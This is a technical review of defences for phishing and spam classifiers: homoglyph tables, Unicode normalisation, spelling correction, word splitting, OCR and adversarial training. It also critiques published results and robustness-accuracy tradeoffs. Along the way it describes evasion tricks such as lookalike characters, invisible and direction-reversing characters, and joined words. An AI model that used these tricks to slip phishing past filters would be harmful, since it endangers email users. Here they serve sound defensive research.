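Unicode, the standard that gives each character a code, includes styled letters and digits for mathematics. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), a study of services that relay traffic through home internet connections, found spammers using these styled characters in place of ordinary ones. One symbol looks like a 9 but has a different code, and the email's transfer encoding turned it into "=F0=9D=9F=BF". A squeezer has to undo the transfer encoding before it can apply the Unicode normalisation form NFKC, which replaces the symbol with an ordinary 9.

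NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a separate letter. Merging it with the Latin "a" takes a table of lookalikes, such as the one that accompanies the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The documentation of a program that uses it, RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*, gives the procedure:

1. Normalise the text, using a form that splits accented letters into a letter and an accent.
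2. Remove ignorable characters, such as zero-width ones.
3. Replace each character listed in the table with its standard lookalike.
4. Normalise the text again.

The result is called a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton look alike. Skeletons are meant for comparing strings, such as a suspicious name with "paypal". Another program's documentation on GitHub quotes the standard's warning against using them to normalise names. For instance, the table replaces "m" with "rn", so "meeting" becomes "rneeting", which isn't in the toy filter's vocabulary. The filter's owner could convert the vocabulary into skeletons too. For a BERT-type model, whose word pieces are fixed, it would be easier to use a smaller table that changes only foreign letters.

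The order of the steps can also matter, because the table disagrees with NFKC on 31 of its about 6,565 characters, as paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For example, NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into "s", while the table turns it into "f".

Homoglyph mapping can badly damage mail in other languages. It would turn the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English-looking "cop". Changing only words that mix alphabets avoids this, but it misses a word like "access" when a sender writes it entirely in Cyrillic letters. Instead of a fixed table, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) explores visual embeddings, which give similar numbers to characters that look alike.

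A defender can also treat mixed alphabets as evidence instead of removing them. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) describes CAPE, a working system for detecting emails in which fraudsters impersonate colleagues or business partners. One of its more than 90 detectors checks for mixed alphabets and invisible characters. Decorative text and some languages mix scripts legitimately, so CAPE weighs this signal together with the others.

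Some odd characters are errors. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports five test emails with characters such as "Â" and "ç", all left by old mail systems rather than an attacker.

Invisible characters are easier to handle, but the squeezer must delete them without leaving a space, or "password" becomes "pass word". Deletion doesn't work for characters that act as commands. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) covers attacks on models that read program code, including attacks that use the backspace and the character that reverses the direction of writing. If a sender puts "yfirev" after a reversing character, a program that supports it displays "verify". Deleting the character leaves "yfirev", so the squeezer has to reverse the text instead.

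### Misspelled and joined words

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one word into another. Many correctors also count swapping two neighbouring letters as one edit. A simple corrector works as follows:

1. Look up each word in a dictionary and leave it unchanged if it is there.
2. Otherwise, find the dictionary words within a maximum edit distance.
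3. Choose the closest, and if several are equally close, the most common.

A six-letter word has about 350 variants one edit away and tens of thousands two edits away. A larger maximum edit distance lets the corrector undo heavier misspelling but also gives it more chances to choose the wrong word.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* uses a maximum of two squeezers, combining spelling correction with word splitting, which divides a string into the most plausible sequence of common words. In the worked example, "settlment" becomes "settlement", "apayment" becomes "a payment" and "travelagency" becomes "travel agency". Joining words can hide two signs of phishing at once. The toy filter gives "Urgent verifyaccount regards" a probability of only 0.21, and splitting the words restores it to 0.82.

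The same system removes information that might have helped the classifier. It replaces links with the word "link" and deletes numbers, so a demand for "$829,49" loses both its amount and the unusual comma, which could have been a warning sign.

Spelling correction can also erase evidence of impersonation. A sender may write "Micros0ft" to evade a filter or to imitate the brand, and correcting it to "Microsoft" makes the email look more authentic. The comparison detector still has the original text, but it flags the email only if the correction changes the classifier's output enough.

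Spelling correctors do little against word substitutions. *TextBugger* (2018) introduced an attack that mixes character edits with word substitutions, and tested a spelling checker against it on film reviews and online comments. The checker fixed many of the character edits but almost none of the substitutions, so an attacker can use more substitutions. The review *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) adds that spelling checks are not suitable against attacks in languages such as Chinese.

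### Merging synonyms

In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) built a squeezer that learns its own groups of equivalent words. They designed this "sequence squeezing" for malware detection, where the classifier reads the sequence of requests, or API calls, that a program makes to the operating system. For example, malware often uses the request HttpSendRequestA, which an attacker can replace with the nearly identical but less suspicious HttpSendRequestW.

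The method has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each call from the calls that tend to occur near it.
2. Merge the two closest embeddings into a group, placed at the average position of its members.
3. Repeat until only half of the groups remain, which reduced 314 calls to 157.
4. Represent each group by the member closest to its centre.
5. Replace every call in an incoming sequence with its group's representative, and compare the classifier's outputs before and after.

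The threshold was the largest change in confidence on any training sequence, 0.18, or an L1 gap of 0.36. This guarantees no false alarms on the training data, but a single unusual sequence can determine the threshold. In a large collection of emails, one badly garbled message could raise it so high that the detector would miss most attacks.

In a static attack with full knowledge of the classifier, the defended system still caught 87% of the altered malware, but it caught only 49% when the attacker used a substitute classifier. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered samples from 91.8% to 90.8%. Reducing the calls to a third as many groups merged unrelated calls and lowered accuracy by 7%, while keeping two-thirds as many left attackers too much freedom.

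Rosenberg and colleagues designed the method to work on language too, but left testing this to future work. Language would probably be much harder, because it has many thousands of words, and word embeddings do not reliably separate opposites such as "good" and "bad". A squeezer that merged "accept" and "decline" would destroy the meaning of many business emails.

### Reading the email as an image

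All the squeezers above need text, but many phishing emails contain hardly any. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 386 phishing emails that users reported to a French anti-spam organisation in 2024.

| Technique | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Main text inside a picture | 47.0% |
| Different content in the plain-text and formatted versions | 21.0% |
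| Meaningful text hidden from the reader | 15.3% |
| Long random strings hidden from the reader | 15.1% |
| Words split by invisible formatting tags | 4.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.3% |

Homoglyphs appeared in only one email. This may understate how often attackers try them, because users can't report emails that a provider has already blocked. Even so, a defence that handles only homoglyphs and misspellings would miss the most common techniques in this sample.

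A defender can counter most of these tricks by displaying the email as the recipient would see it and extracting the words from a screenshot with optical character recognition (OCR). This removes hidden text, rejoins split words and makes text inside pictures readable. Suppose a sender adds the hidden words "meeting meeting" to the toy phishing email. The phishing probability is 0.33 for the source text and 0.82 for the displayed text, a gap of 0.97 when the differences for both classes are added. Legitimate newsletters also contain hidden text, often a short summary for the inbox preview, so the threshold for this gap would need to be set on real mail.

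Dalmiere and colleagues note that OCR takes a lot of computation at scale, and that poor image quality, complex backgrounds and unusual fonts make it less accurate. CAPE limits the computation by applying OCR only to images inside emails. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) shows that OCR is also open to evasion attacks, because tiny changes to an image of text can alter the words it extracts. A picture of an email also shows a link's text but not necessarily its address, so the filter still needs the email's source.

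### Has anyone tested the comparison detector on email?

No published study appears to test the comparison detector on email. Most email studies only clean the input. *Robust ML-based Detection*, for example, trains its classifiers on cleaned emails and cleans each incoming message in the same way. Because these classifiers are not trained on uncleaned emails, a large difference between their outputs before and after cleaning might reflect unfamiliar formatting rather than an attack.

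The closest test on ordinary language used film reviews. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that synonym attacks tend to choose rare words. On long reviews, one such attack, PWWS, typically chose substitutes about a twelfth as common as the words they replaced. Their squeezer therefore replaces each rare word with its most common synonym or near neighbour. The detector flags the text if this lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label by more than a threshold.

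In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled negative. The squeezer restored "smart" and "sweet", and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence. On long reviews, the detector found 76% of the successful PWWS attacks and flagged 9% of the unaltered reviews. On short reviews, it found 66% and flagged 11%. The squeezer would not replace "confirm" in the toy email, because that word is already common.

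Attacks could be easier or harder to detect in email than in film reviews. Most text squeezers leave a correctly written email unchanged, so the gap between the classifier's outputs before and after squeezing is zero, and the threshold could be very low. But real mail contains many typos, surnames, product codes and foreign words. If a squeezer often changed the classifier's output on such mail, the threshold would have to rise, and attacks with small gaps would get through.

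## How well do spelling correction and text normalisation protect email classifiers?

Spelling correction can undo most of the damage from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In the most detailed test on phishing emails, it restored the correct label to 94% of the emails that one character attack had got past a classifier, while basic text cleaning restored 16%. But the attack software had only had to evade the classifier without the corrector. Several classifiers also caught fewer unaltered phishing emails when trained on corrected text.

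### Old phishing for training, new phishing for testing

In the test reported in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues split their emails by time period, because a real filter has to classify mail written after its training ended.

| Use | Legitimate emails | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Training and first test | 120,000, from 1997 to mid-2001 | 29,500, from 2005 to 2014 |
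| Deployment test | 22,458, from 2001 to 2002 | 4,491, from 2015 to 2024 |

All the legitimate emails come from Enron, an American energy company, and are older than the phishing emails. A classifier could therefore tell the two apart partly by company jargon or signs of when they were written, which would make it look better at detecting phishing than it is.

Kulal and colleagues prepared the emails in two ways. Basic cleaning removes numbers, special characters and very common words, and replaces links with a fixed word. Advanced cleaning adds a spelling corrector and a word splitter. They trained five kinds of classifier on each version: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a small neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and nearest neighbours, which gives an email the most common label among the training emails most similar to it.

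In the attack tests, Kulal and colleagues gave each classifier the average of the Word2Vec embeddings of an email's words. Word2Vec learns a word's embedding from the words that tend to appear near it. A word that never occurred in the training emails has no embedding, so it drops out, just as "verfiy" did in the toy filter.

### Recovering the altered emails

The researchers attacked 498 of the later phishing emails with four tools that change characters. They then cleaned every email that had evaded the classifier and classified it again. For three of the attacks, the table shows how many of these emails the classifier caught after cleaning.

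| Classifier | Attack | Basic cleaning | Advanced cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | DeepWordBug | 67 of 423 (15.8%) | 406 of 431 (94.2%) |
| Logistic regression | Custom mixture of typos and homoglyphs | 53 of 365 (14.5%) | 350 of 374 (93.6%) |
| Logistic regression | TextBugger, character edits only | 115 of 320 (35.9%) | 232 of 415 (55.9%) |
| Neural network | DeepWordBug | 58 of 318 (18.2%) | 366 of 412 (88.8%) |
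| Neural network | Custom mixture of typos and homoglyphs | 61 of 276 (22.1%) | 340 of 382 (89.0%) |
| Neural network | TextBugger, character edits only | 115 of 277 (41.5%) | 257 of 408 (63.0%) |

Advanced cleaning was much less effective against TextBugger, probably because that attack altered far more of each email. Against logistic regression, TextBugger changed 57% of the words on average, while DeepWordBug changed 22% and the custom attack 20%.

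Correctors often fail to find the original word. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models rather than email, a corrector with the same limit of two edits restored 67% of the damaged words. At that rate, about 7% of the words in a DeepWordBug email would still be wrong after correction, which a classifier can easily tolerate, but 19% would still be wrong in a TextBugger email, which is too many.

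Some of the published figures are unreliable. The random forest has identical results for two different attacks, including the number of queries. The support vector machine with basic cleaning caught between 81.5% and 92.2% of the emails before the attack, depending on the attack tested, although the emails and the classifier should have been the same each time. It is also the only classifier that seemed to recover more emails with basic cleaning than with advanced cleaning under DeepWordBug (85.1% against 77.5%), so this exception may well be an error.

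The fourth attack makes at most one typo per word and rarely succeeded against logistic regression. The paper reports a 71.79% recovery rate for this attack with advanced cleaning, but its own counts (14 out of 25) give 56%.

### What the recovery rate measures

The experiment ran in this order:

1. Clean the emails and train the classifier on them.
2. Let the attack software alter a cleaned phishing email, querying the classifier directly, until the label changes to "legitimate".
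3. Run the altered email through the corrector.
4. Classify the corrected email.

A working filter would correct the spelling of every message before classifying it, including the attacker's test messages, so a misspelling such as "verfiy" would not change the score. In the experiment, the attack software counted the misspelling as a success and stopped. The 94.2% figure therefore applies to a static attack, one not adapted to the corrector.

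Under DeepWordBug, the accuracy of the logistic regression trained on corrected text fell from 88.96% to 2.41%, or 12 of 498 emails. This result doesn't measure the complete filter either, because the corrector was switched off during the search. Assuming the 12 emails remain correctly classified after cleaning, the complete filter would correctly classify 12 + 406 = 418 of the 498 altered emails, or 83.9%. The same calculation for basic cleaning gives 82 emails, or 16.5%.

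The complete filter does almost as well against a sender who doesn't know about the corrector as it does on unaltered phishing. If the sender can test messages on the complete filter, its accuracy would presumably be somewhere between 2.4% and 83.9%, and the experiment doesn't give a narrower range.

Correcting the training emails also seems to have made some classifiers easier to fool when the corrector was off. The neural network's accuracy under DeepWordBug was 28.5% after training on emails with basic cleaning and 4.6% after training on corrected emails. Under TextBugger, the figures were 36.7% and 5.4%. Emails with basic cleaning still contain real misspellings, and Word2Vec gave an embedding to every word that occurred at least once. The corrector removed many of these misspellings, which probably left the classifier with fewer examples of damaged text to learn from.

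### Results before any attack

The corrector also affected performance on unaltered mail. Each cell in this table gives the figure for basic cleaning, then the figure for advanced cleaning. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing.

| Classifier | Recall, 498 attacked emails before alteration | Recall, all 4,491 later phishing emails | False-positive rate |
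|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.0% → 89.0% | 86.3% → 86.2% | 3.8% → 4.4% |
| Neural network | 92.4% → 87.3% | 90.1% → 93.1% | 3.6% → 5.5% |
| Random forest | 83.7% → 63.5% | 86.0% → 76.6% | 5.5% → 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.5% → 47.9% | 81.3% → 66.2% | 3.7% → 1.1% |
| Support vector machine | Inconsistent | 90.8% → 92.5% | 5.9% → 5.5% |

With advanced cleaning, nearest neighbours and the random forest missed many more phishing emails but flagged fewer legitimate ones. This could be partly because the scores shifted relative to the threshold, which the filter's owner could correct by adjusting the threshold. On the full set, the neural network caught more phishing but also raised more false alarms.

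On the 498 emails, however, the neural network caught less phishing after correction. If these emails were a random sample, each classifier's recall on them should be within about three percentage points of its recall on the full set. The gap is almost six points for the neural network and 18 for nearest neighbours, so either the sample was not random or the two tests used different versions of the classifiers. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the emails.

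Kulal and colleagues' tables show that the classifiers with advanced cleaning did not consistently outperform the others, although the paper concludes that they did. On the later emails, advanced cleaning raised the F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for nine of the fifteen combinations of classifier and text representation and lowered it for six. It helped all five classifiers that used TF-IDF, but only one of the five that used Word2Vec.

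A neural network without spelling correction had the highest F1-score on the later emails, 86.6%. With correction, the same kind of network scored 84.4%. Its score on emails from the training period had been 99.5%, so the change of period made a much larger difference than spelling correction.

### A learned corrector compared with adversarial training

Kulal and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and no published study seems to compare it with spelling correction on email. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) compared the two defences on single sentences from film reviews. They placed a small neural network in front of a classifier to guess the intended word from its letters and the rest of the sentence.

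The network represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Verify" and "verfiy" therefore have the same representation, since only the order of their middle letters differs. Dropped, added and mistyped letters do change the representation. To handle these, Pruthi and colleagues corrupted ordinary reviews and trained the network to predict the original words.

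The attack tried every allowed edit to find one that changed the label. It could swap, drop, add or replace letters between the first and last letters of any word with at least four letters. Unlike the test on phishing emails, it ran against the corrector and the classifier together. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier.

| Defence | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
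| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Learned word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training improved BERT's performance by 1.2 points against one edit but reduced it by 4.4 points against two, while the word recogniser improved it by 29.2 and 43.4 points respectively. Pruthi and colleagues found that the adversarially trained models fitted their training data well but did not cope with misspellings of new words. The recogniser was trained directly to restore words, whereas in adversarial training BERT had only each sentence's label to learn from.

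This seems to conflict with Sajad's result on email, where training on random typos helped greatly. The main difference is probably that Sajad also tested on random typos, while this attack searched for the most damaging edit. The film reviews were also single sentences, in which one word such as "beautiful" may decide the label. A phishing email usually contains more evidence for the classifier to use, so one edit should do less damage.

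The comparison favours the recogniser because it relies on the first and last letters of each word, which the attack was not allowed to change. A phisher who writes "werify" for "verify" would face a weaker defence than the one measured here.

### Why the most accurate corrector was not the safest

Pruthi and colleagues tried several ways of handling words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. One version passed these words to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, which reduced the share of wrongly recognised words to 6.9%. Another replaced each of them with the neutral word "a". It got 10.6% of words wrong but protected BERT better, with 75.0% accuracy under one edit compared with 73.0% for the first version.

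They explain this by the number of different inputs that an attacker can produce, which they call the sensitivity of the corrector:

sensitivity = average of (number of distinct outputs / number of altered versions)

Suppose a sender tries 100 misspellings of "verify" and the corrector restores 90 of them. If it leaves the other ten unchanged, the classifier receives 11 different inputs, and the sensitivity is 11%. If it replaces all ten with the neutral word "a", the classifier receives only two, and the sensitivity is 2%, which leaves the attacker one alternative to the original word instead of ten. In the experiment, the sensitivity for BERT was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

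The neutral word can replace correctly spelled names. In a separate task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, this lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences from 89% to 84%. Names of people, companies and products are common in business email, so this version would need testing on real mail before anyone used it in a filter.

### Google's typo-resistant encoder

Google's RETVec, introduced in 2023, builds tolerance for typos into the numbers that represent each word, so it needs no separate corrector. Bursztein and colleagues tested it with a small BERT model on news articles, using DeepWordBug, TextBugger and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues. On average, the attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a standard system that splits words into pieces. The attacks still reduced the RETVec model's accuracy from 93.7% to 51.7%.

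Most of the improvement came from representing words by their characters. The attack success rate was almost as low (45.6%) without the small network that had learned to give misspellings similar numbers as with it. The network did raise accuracy on random typos by up to 15%.

The 38% improvement that Google reported for Gmail is the share of previously missed spam that the new model caught. Bursztein and colleagues explain that the figure comes from an internal test with a false-positive rate of 0.80%. Recall rose by only about 0.51 percentage points, because the old model already caught nearly all spam. The old model must have missed about 0.51/0.38 = 1.3% of spam, and the new one about 0.8%.

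Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* reports that the amount of missed spam fell by nearly 18%, less than half of the reduction in the internal test. Both figures could be right, because the internal test held the false-positive rate fixed, while Google also reported a 19.4% fall in false positives in Gmail. A higher spam threshold would reduce false positives but also let through some spam that the improved model could otherwise catch.

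Google also reported that the model needed 83% less time on the company's specialised processors, which would be a good reason to adopt RETVec even if nobody were trying to evade the classifier.

### Homoglyph tables on email

Adjei and Ayivor (2025), in *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency*, measured how much the completeness of a homoglyph lookup table matters for detecting business email fraud. Their 7,990 emails were legitimate Enron mail and fraudulent emails written by GPT-4, and they added homoglyphs and invisible characters to 30% of the fraudulent ones. The table shows how many of these altered emails two classifiers caught.

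| Classifier | No table | Small table | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using 35 features, such as counts of money words | 50.7% | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| Logistic regression with TF-IDF | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The full table greatly improved the decision trees' results but made little difference to the logistic regression's. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 276 altered emails. If so, the table helped the logistic regression catch just one more email.

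Adjei and Ayivor suggest that features based on whole words are less affected by a change to a single character. This is doubtful, since one homoglyph is enough to hide a word from a word-count model. The emails may have been too easy to tell apart. The fraudulent emails GPT-4 wrote differ from Enron's office mail in many ways, so a classifier that loses a few words still has many other clues. If the training emails kept their homoglyphs, the classifier may also have learned to treat them as a sign of fraud.

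Even a small gap in a table of lookalike characters can leave some text uncorrected. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, used a table of 47 lookalikes, while the full Unicode list has 1,861 that map to basic Latin characters. The table covered almost everything the attack used but lacked the Cyrillic version of the capital "I", so it restored only 31% of the altered documents exactly. The others remained readable and very close to the originals, so a classifier would probably have little trouble with them, but a filter that looks for an exact brand name could still miss it.

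### Where to normalise the text

A more recent experiment compares normalisation with training on altered text and tests the two together. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained detectors for AI-written text on a collection that included altered copies of many documents. They normalised the training texts, the incoming texts, both or neither. The table shows the share of AI-written texts, including texts altered in twelve ways, that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

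| Training texts | Incoming texts left as they are | Incoming texts normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Left as they are | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Normalising the training texts removed useful training data. A document with homoglyphs became identical to its original, so the researchers' software discarded it as a duplicate. In one sample, this removed 35.4% of the texts. The detector was therefore trained without examples of homoglyphs, invisible characters or altered spacing, which is why it did so badly when the incoming texts were not normalised.

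Training on altered text and normalising incoming text were about equally effective alone, with detection at 93.8% and 94.5%, and worked best together. When the training texts were left unaltered, normalisation lowered detection on unaltered text only from 97.2% to 97.0%. Other people had made the altered copies in advance, without targeting this detector, so the comparison covers only static attacks and a simpler method than full adversarial training.

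The gain from normalisation came from only two of the twelve kinds of change, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. Detection rose from 11% to 97% for homoglyphs and from 1% to 97% for zero-width spaces.

If the result carries over to email, a filter's owner should keep the altered emails in the training data and normalise only incoming messages. Normalisation could then cover the homoglyphs that training on other attacks handled poorly in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. Spelling correction may need a different arrangement, because it changes many more ordinary words than a homoglyph table. If a classifier is trained only on uncorrected mail, corrected messages might differ too much from its training data. The phishing experiment did not include that combination.

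## What do these defences cost on ordinary mail?

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but email studies report almost no loss. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. The accuracy of Sajad's email classifier went from 98.0% to 98.1% with both of his defences. The email figures probably understate the loss, because the datasets are easy and accuracy changes little when false alarms increase.

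### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a simple example. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width *ε* that alternate between two classes. An attacker can move any point by up to *ε*. A classifier that labels each stripe correctly makes no mistakes on unaltered points, but every point is within *ε* of a neighbouring stripe, so the attacker can cause an error on any of them. A classifier that gives all points the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error rate.

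| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same label | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The columns follow from a general rule:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of the two, or 100% minus the accuracy under the strongest allowed attack.

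Zhang and colleagues turned this rule into a training method called TRADES, which minimises:

E[ *φ*(*f*(*x*) · *y*) + max over *x′* of *φ*(*f*(*x*) · *f*(*x′*)/*λ*) ]

Here *f*(*x*) is the score, *y* is +1 or −1 for the true class, and *φ* is a loss that shrinks as the value in brackets grows. The first term rewards correct labels. The second penalises the classifier if an altered version *x′* gets a very different score from the original. A larger *λ* gives accuracy more weight relative to robustness, the reverse of the *λ* in Sajad's formula.

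In the striped example, the attacker can move a point into a stripe where its true class is different. An email perturbation keeps the message's meaning, so this conflict doesn't arise for a human reader. It can still arise for a classifier if its representation discards the difference between a phishing email and a legitimate one. The toy filter, for instance, can't tell the misspelled phishing email from the finance department's legitimate note. A squeezer can cause the same problem if it turns a phishing email and a legitimate one into the same text, because a classifier that reads only that text must get one of them wrong.

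### Giving up useful clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a conflict between one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue, which in an email might be a request for a password, agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. Each weak clue, such as a small habit of wording, barely predicts the label alone, but the average of all the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time.

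Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak clues, each with a mean of +0.03 in phishing, −0.03 in legitimate mail and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can lower each clue in a phishing email by just 0.06 shifts the expected average from +0.03 to −0.03, the same as for legitimate mail.

The conflict is easiest to see with 1,000 emails:

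1. The strong clue is misleading in 50 of them.
2. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it must get at least 40 of these 50 right. It can do this only by trusting the weak clues over the strong one.
3. The attacker reverses the weak clues in the other 950 emails. These now look like emails of the opposite class with a misleading strong clue.
4. The classifier trusts the weak clues again and gets at least 80% of the 950 wrong.

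Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness lowers accuracy on clean data by at least four points.

This robust classifier relies on one clue, whereas the robust version of the toy filter spread its weight over more words, because the attackers differ. The toy filter's attacker could hide only one word, while this one can change every weak clue slightly. A sender who misspells a word or two is closer to the toy attacker, and a sender who rewrites the whole email is closer to the attacker Tsipras and colleagues describe. Robustness to typos may therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary mail much less than robustness to rewriting does.

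### Can more data remove the conflict?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on real images. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as the largest change researchers usually allow an attacker to make. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be both accurate and robust, because the allowed change is less than half the distance to another class.

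Email text may not have such gaps. A phisher can copy a real security notice and change only the link, leaving the wording identical. Even without copying, the wording can be very close. Sajad's defended classifier flagged, with 59% confidence, a legitimate sign-in alert that told the reader to open the official app.

A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to train. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for one family of tasks. Each task has a perfectly robust classifier, but any learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

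Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute much of the loss to a shortage of data. Even correctly labelled altered examples can do harm, because fitting them forces the model to follow local details. With few examples, this can spoil its predictions elsewhere. Their remedy, robust self-training, has three steps:

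1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large amount of unlabelled data.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on both.

On small photographs, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% and adversarial training 87.3%. Robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images reached 91.8%, and it raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training also improved with the same extra images, to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

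Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few examples and reduced it when they had many. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that may reconcile the two findings. For small perturbations, the gap in clean accuracy first widens as the data grow and then closes, but it never closes for perturbations large enough to change the true label.

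Mail providers have plenty of unlabelled mail for self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels the mail used to train the robust one. But the ordinary classifier would label some new kinds of phishing as legitimate, and the robust classifier would learn those mistakes. More data alone may also do little for robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 36 image models, ten times as much data reduced attack success by only 3.2% on average.

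### Why email studies report almost no loss

One possible reason clean accuracy doesn't fall is that the perturbations in training are weak. Sajad chose the size of his embedding perturbations partly to preserve clean accuracy, which partly explains why he found no loss. Training with stronger perturbations can lower clean accuracy. In an image experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training against larger pixel changes lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

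*Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes prepared changes to text messages that barely altered the confidence of an undefended DistilBERT spam detector. Training on such changes would probably have little effect on accuracy on ordinary mail, because the model can already handle them.

Weak perturbations don't explain everything, though. Sajad's training on random typos helped greatly under heavy noise but lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points.

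Easy datasets are a better explanation. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same eight datasets. These consist mainly of English emails from before 2010 and often label spam as phishing. When Pajola and colleagues rebuilt several detectors, most were almost perfect on the dataset they were trained on and did worse on others.

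In many datasets, the phishing and legitimate emails come from different sources, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses a dataset of 2,500 phishing emails from the Nazario collection and 2,500 legitimate emails from Enron. In *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026), the words "enron", "vince" and "houston" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail.

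The dataset in *PhishSigma++* (2026) shows how far this shortcut could go:

| Source | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 11,419 | 0 |
| Phishing Pot | 0 | 7,893 |
| Nazario | 0 | 4,818 |
| SpamAssassin | 3,152 | 1,860 |

A classifier that recognised only the source, and labelled everything from SpamAssassin legitimate, would be right about 94% of the time.

Taking the ordinary mail from Enron and the spam from elsewhere would hide the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues describe. An Enron email contains so many signs of its origin that a few typos can't remove them. A classifier can then be both accurate and robust by relying on the source, which almost always indicates the right label, but that clue is missing in an organisation's real inbox.

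Some studies also omit the figures needed to show any loss of performance on ordinary mail. *Every Character Counts* gives no score on unaltered mail for its adversarially trained networks, and Sajad does not report a false-positive rate for each model. In the results that Kulal and colleagues report for unaltered mail, spelling correction lowered the phishing recall of several classifiers.

### What accuracy hides

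Ahmed and Pourmoafi describe a hypothetical organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, 2% of which are phishing. Suppose its filter has a recall of 98%, and a new defence leaves recall unchanged but raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 980 | 980 |
| Phishing emails missed | 20 | 20 |
| Legitimate emails flagged | 49 | 147 |
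| Accuracy | 99.86% | 99.67% |
| Precision | 95.2% | 87.0% |

Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but false alarms triple. If staff spend five minutes on each one, the 98 extra false alarms a day take about eight hours. Precision falls more when phishing is rarer. If only 1% of the mail were phishing, it would fall from 91% to 77%.

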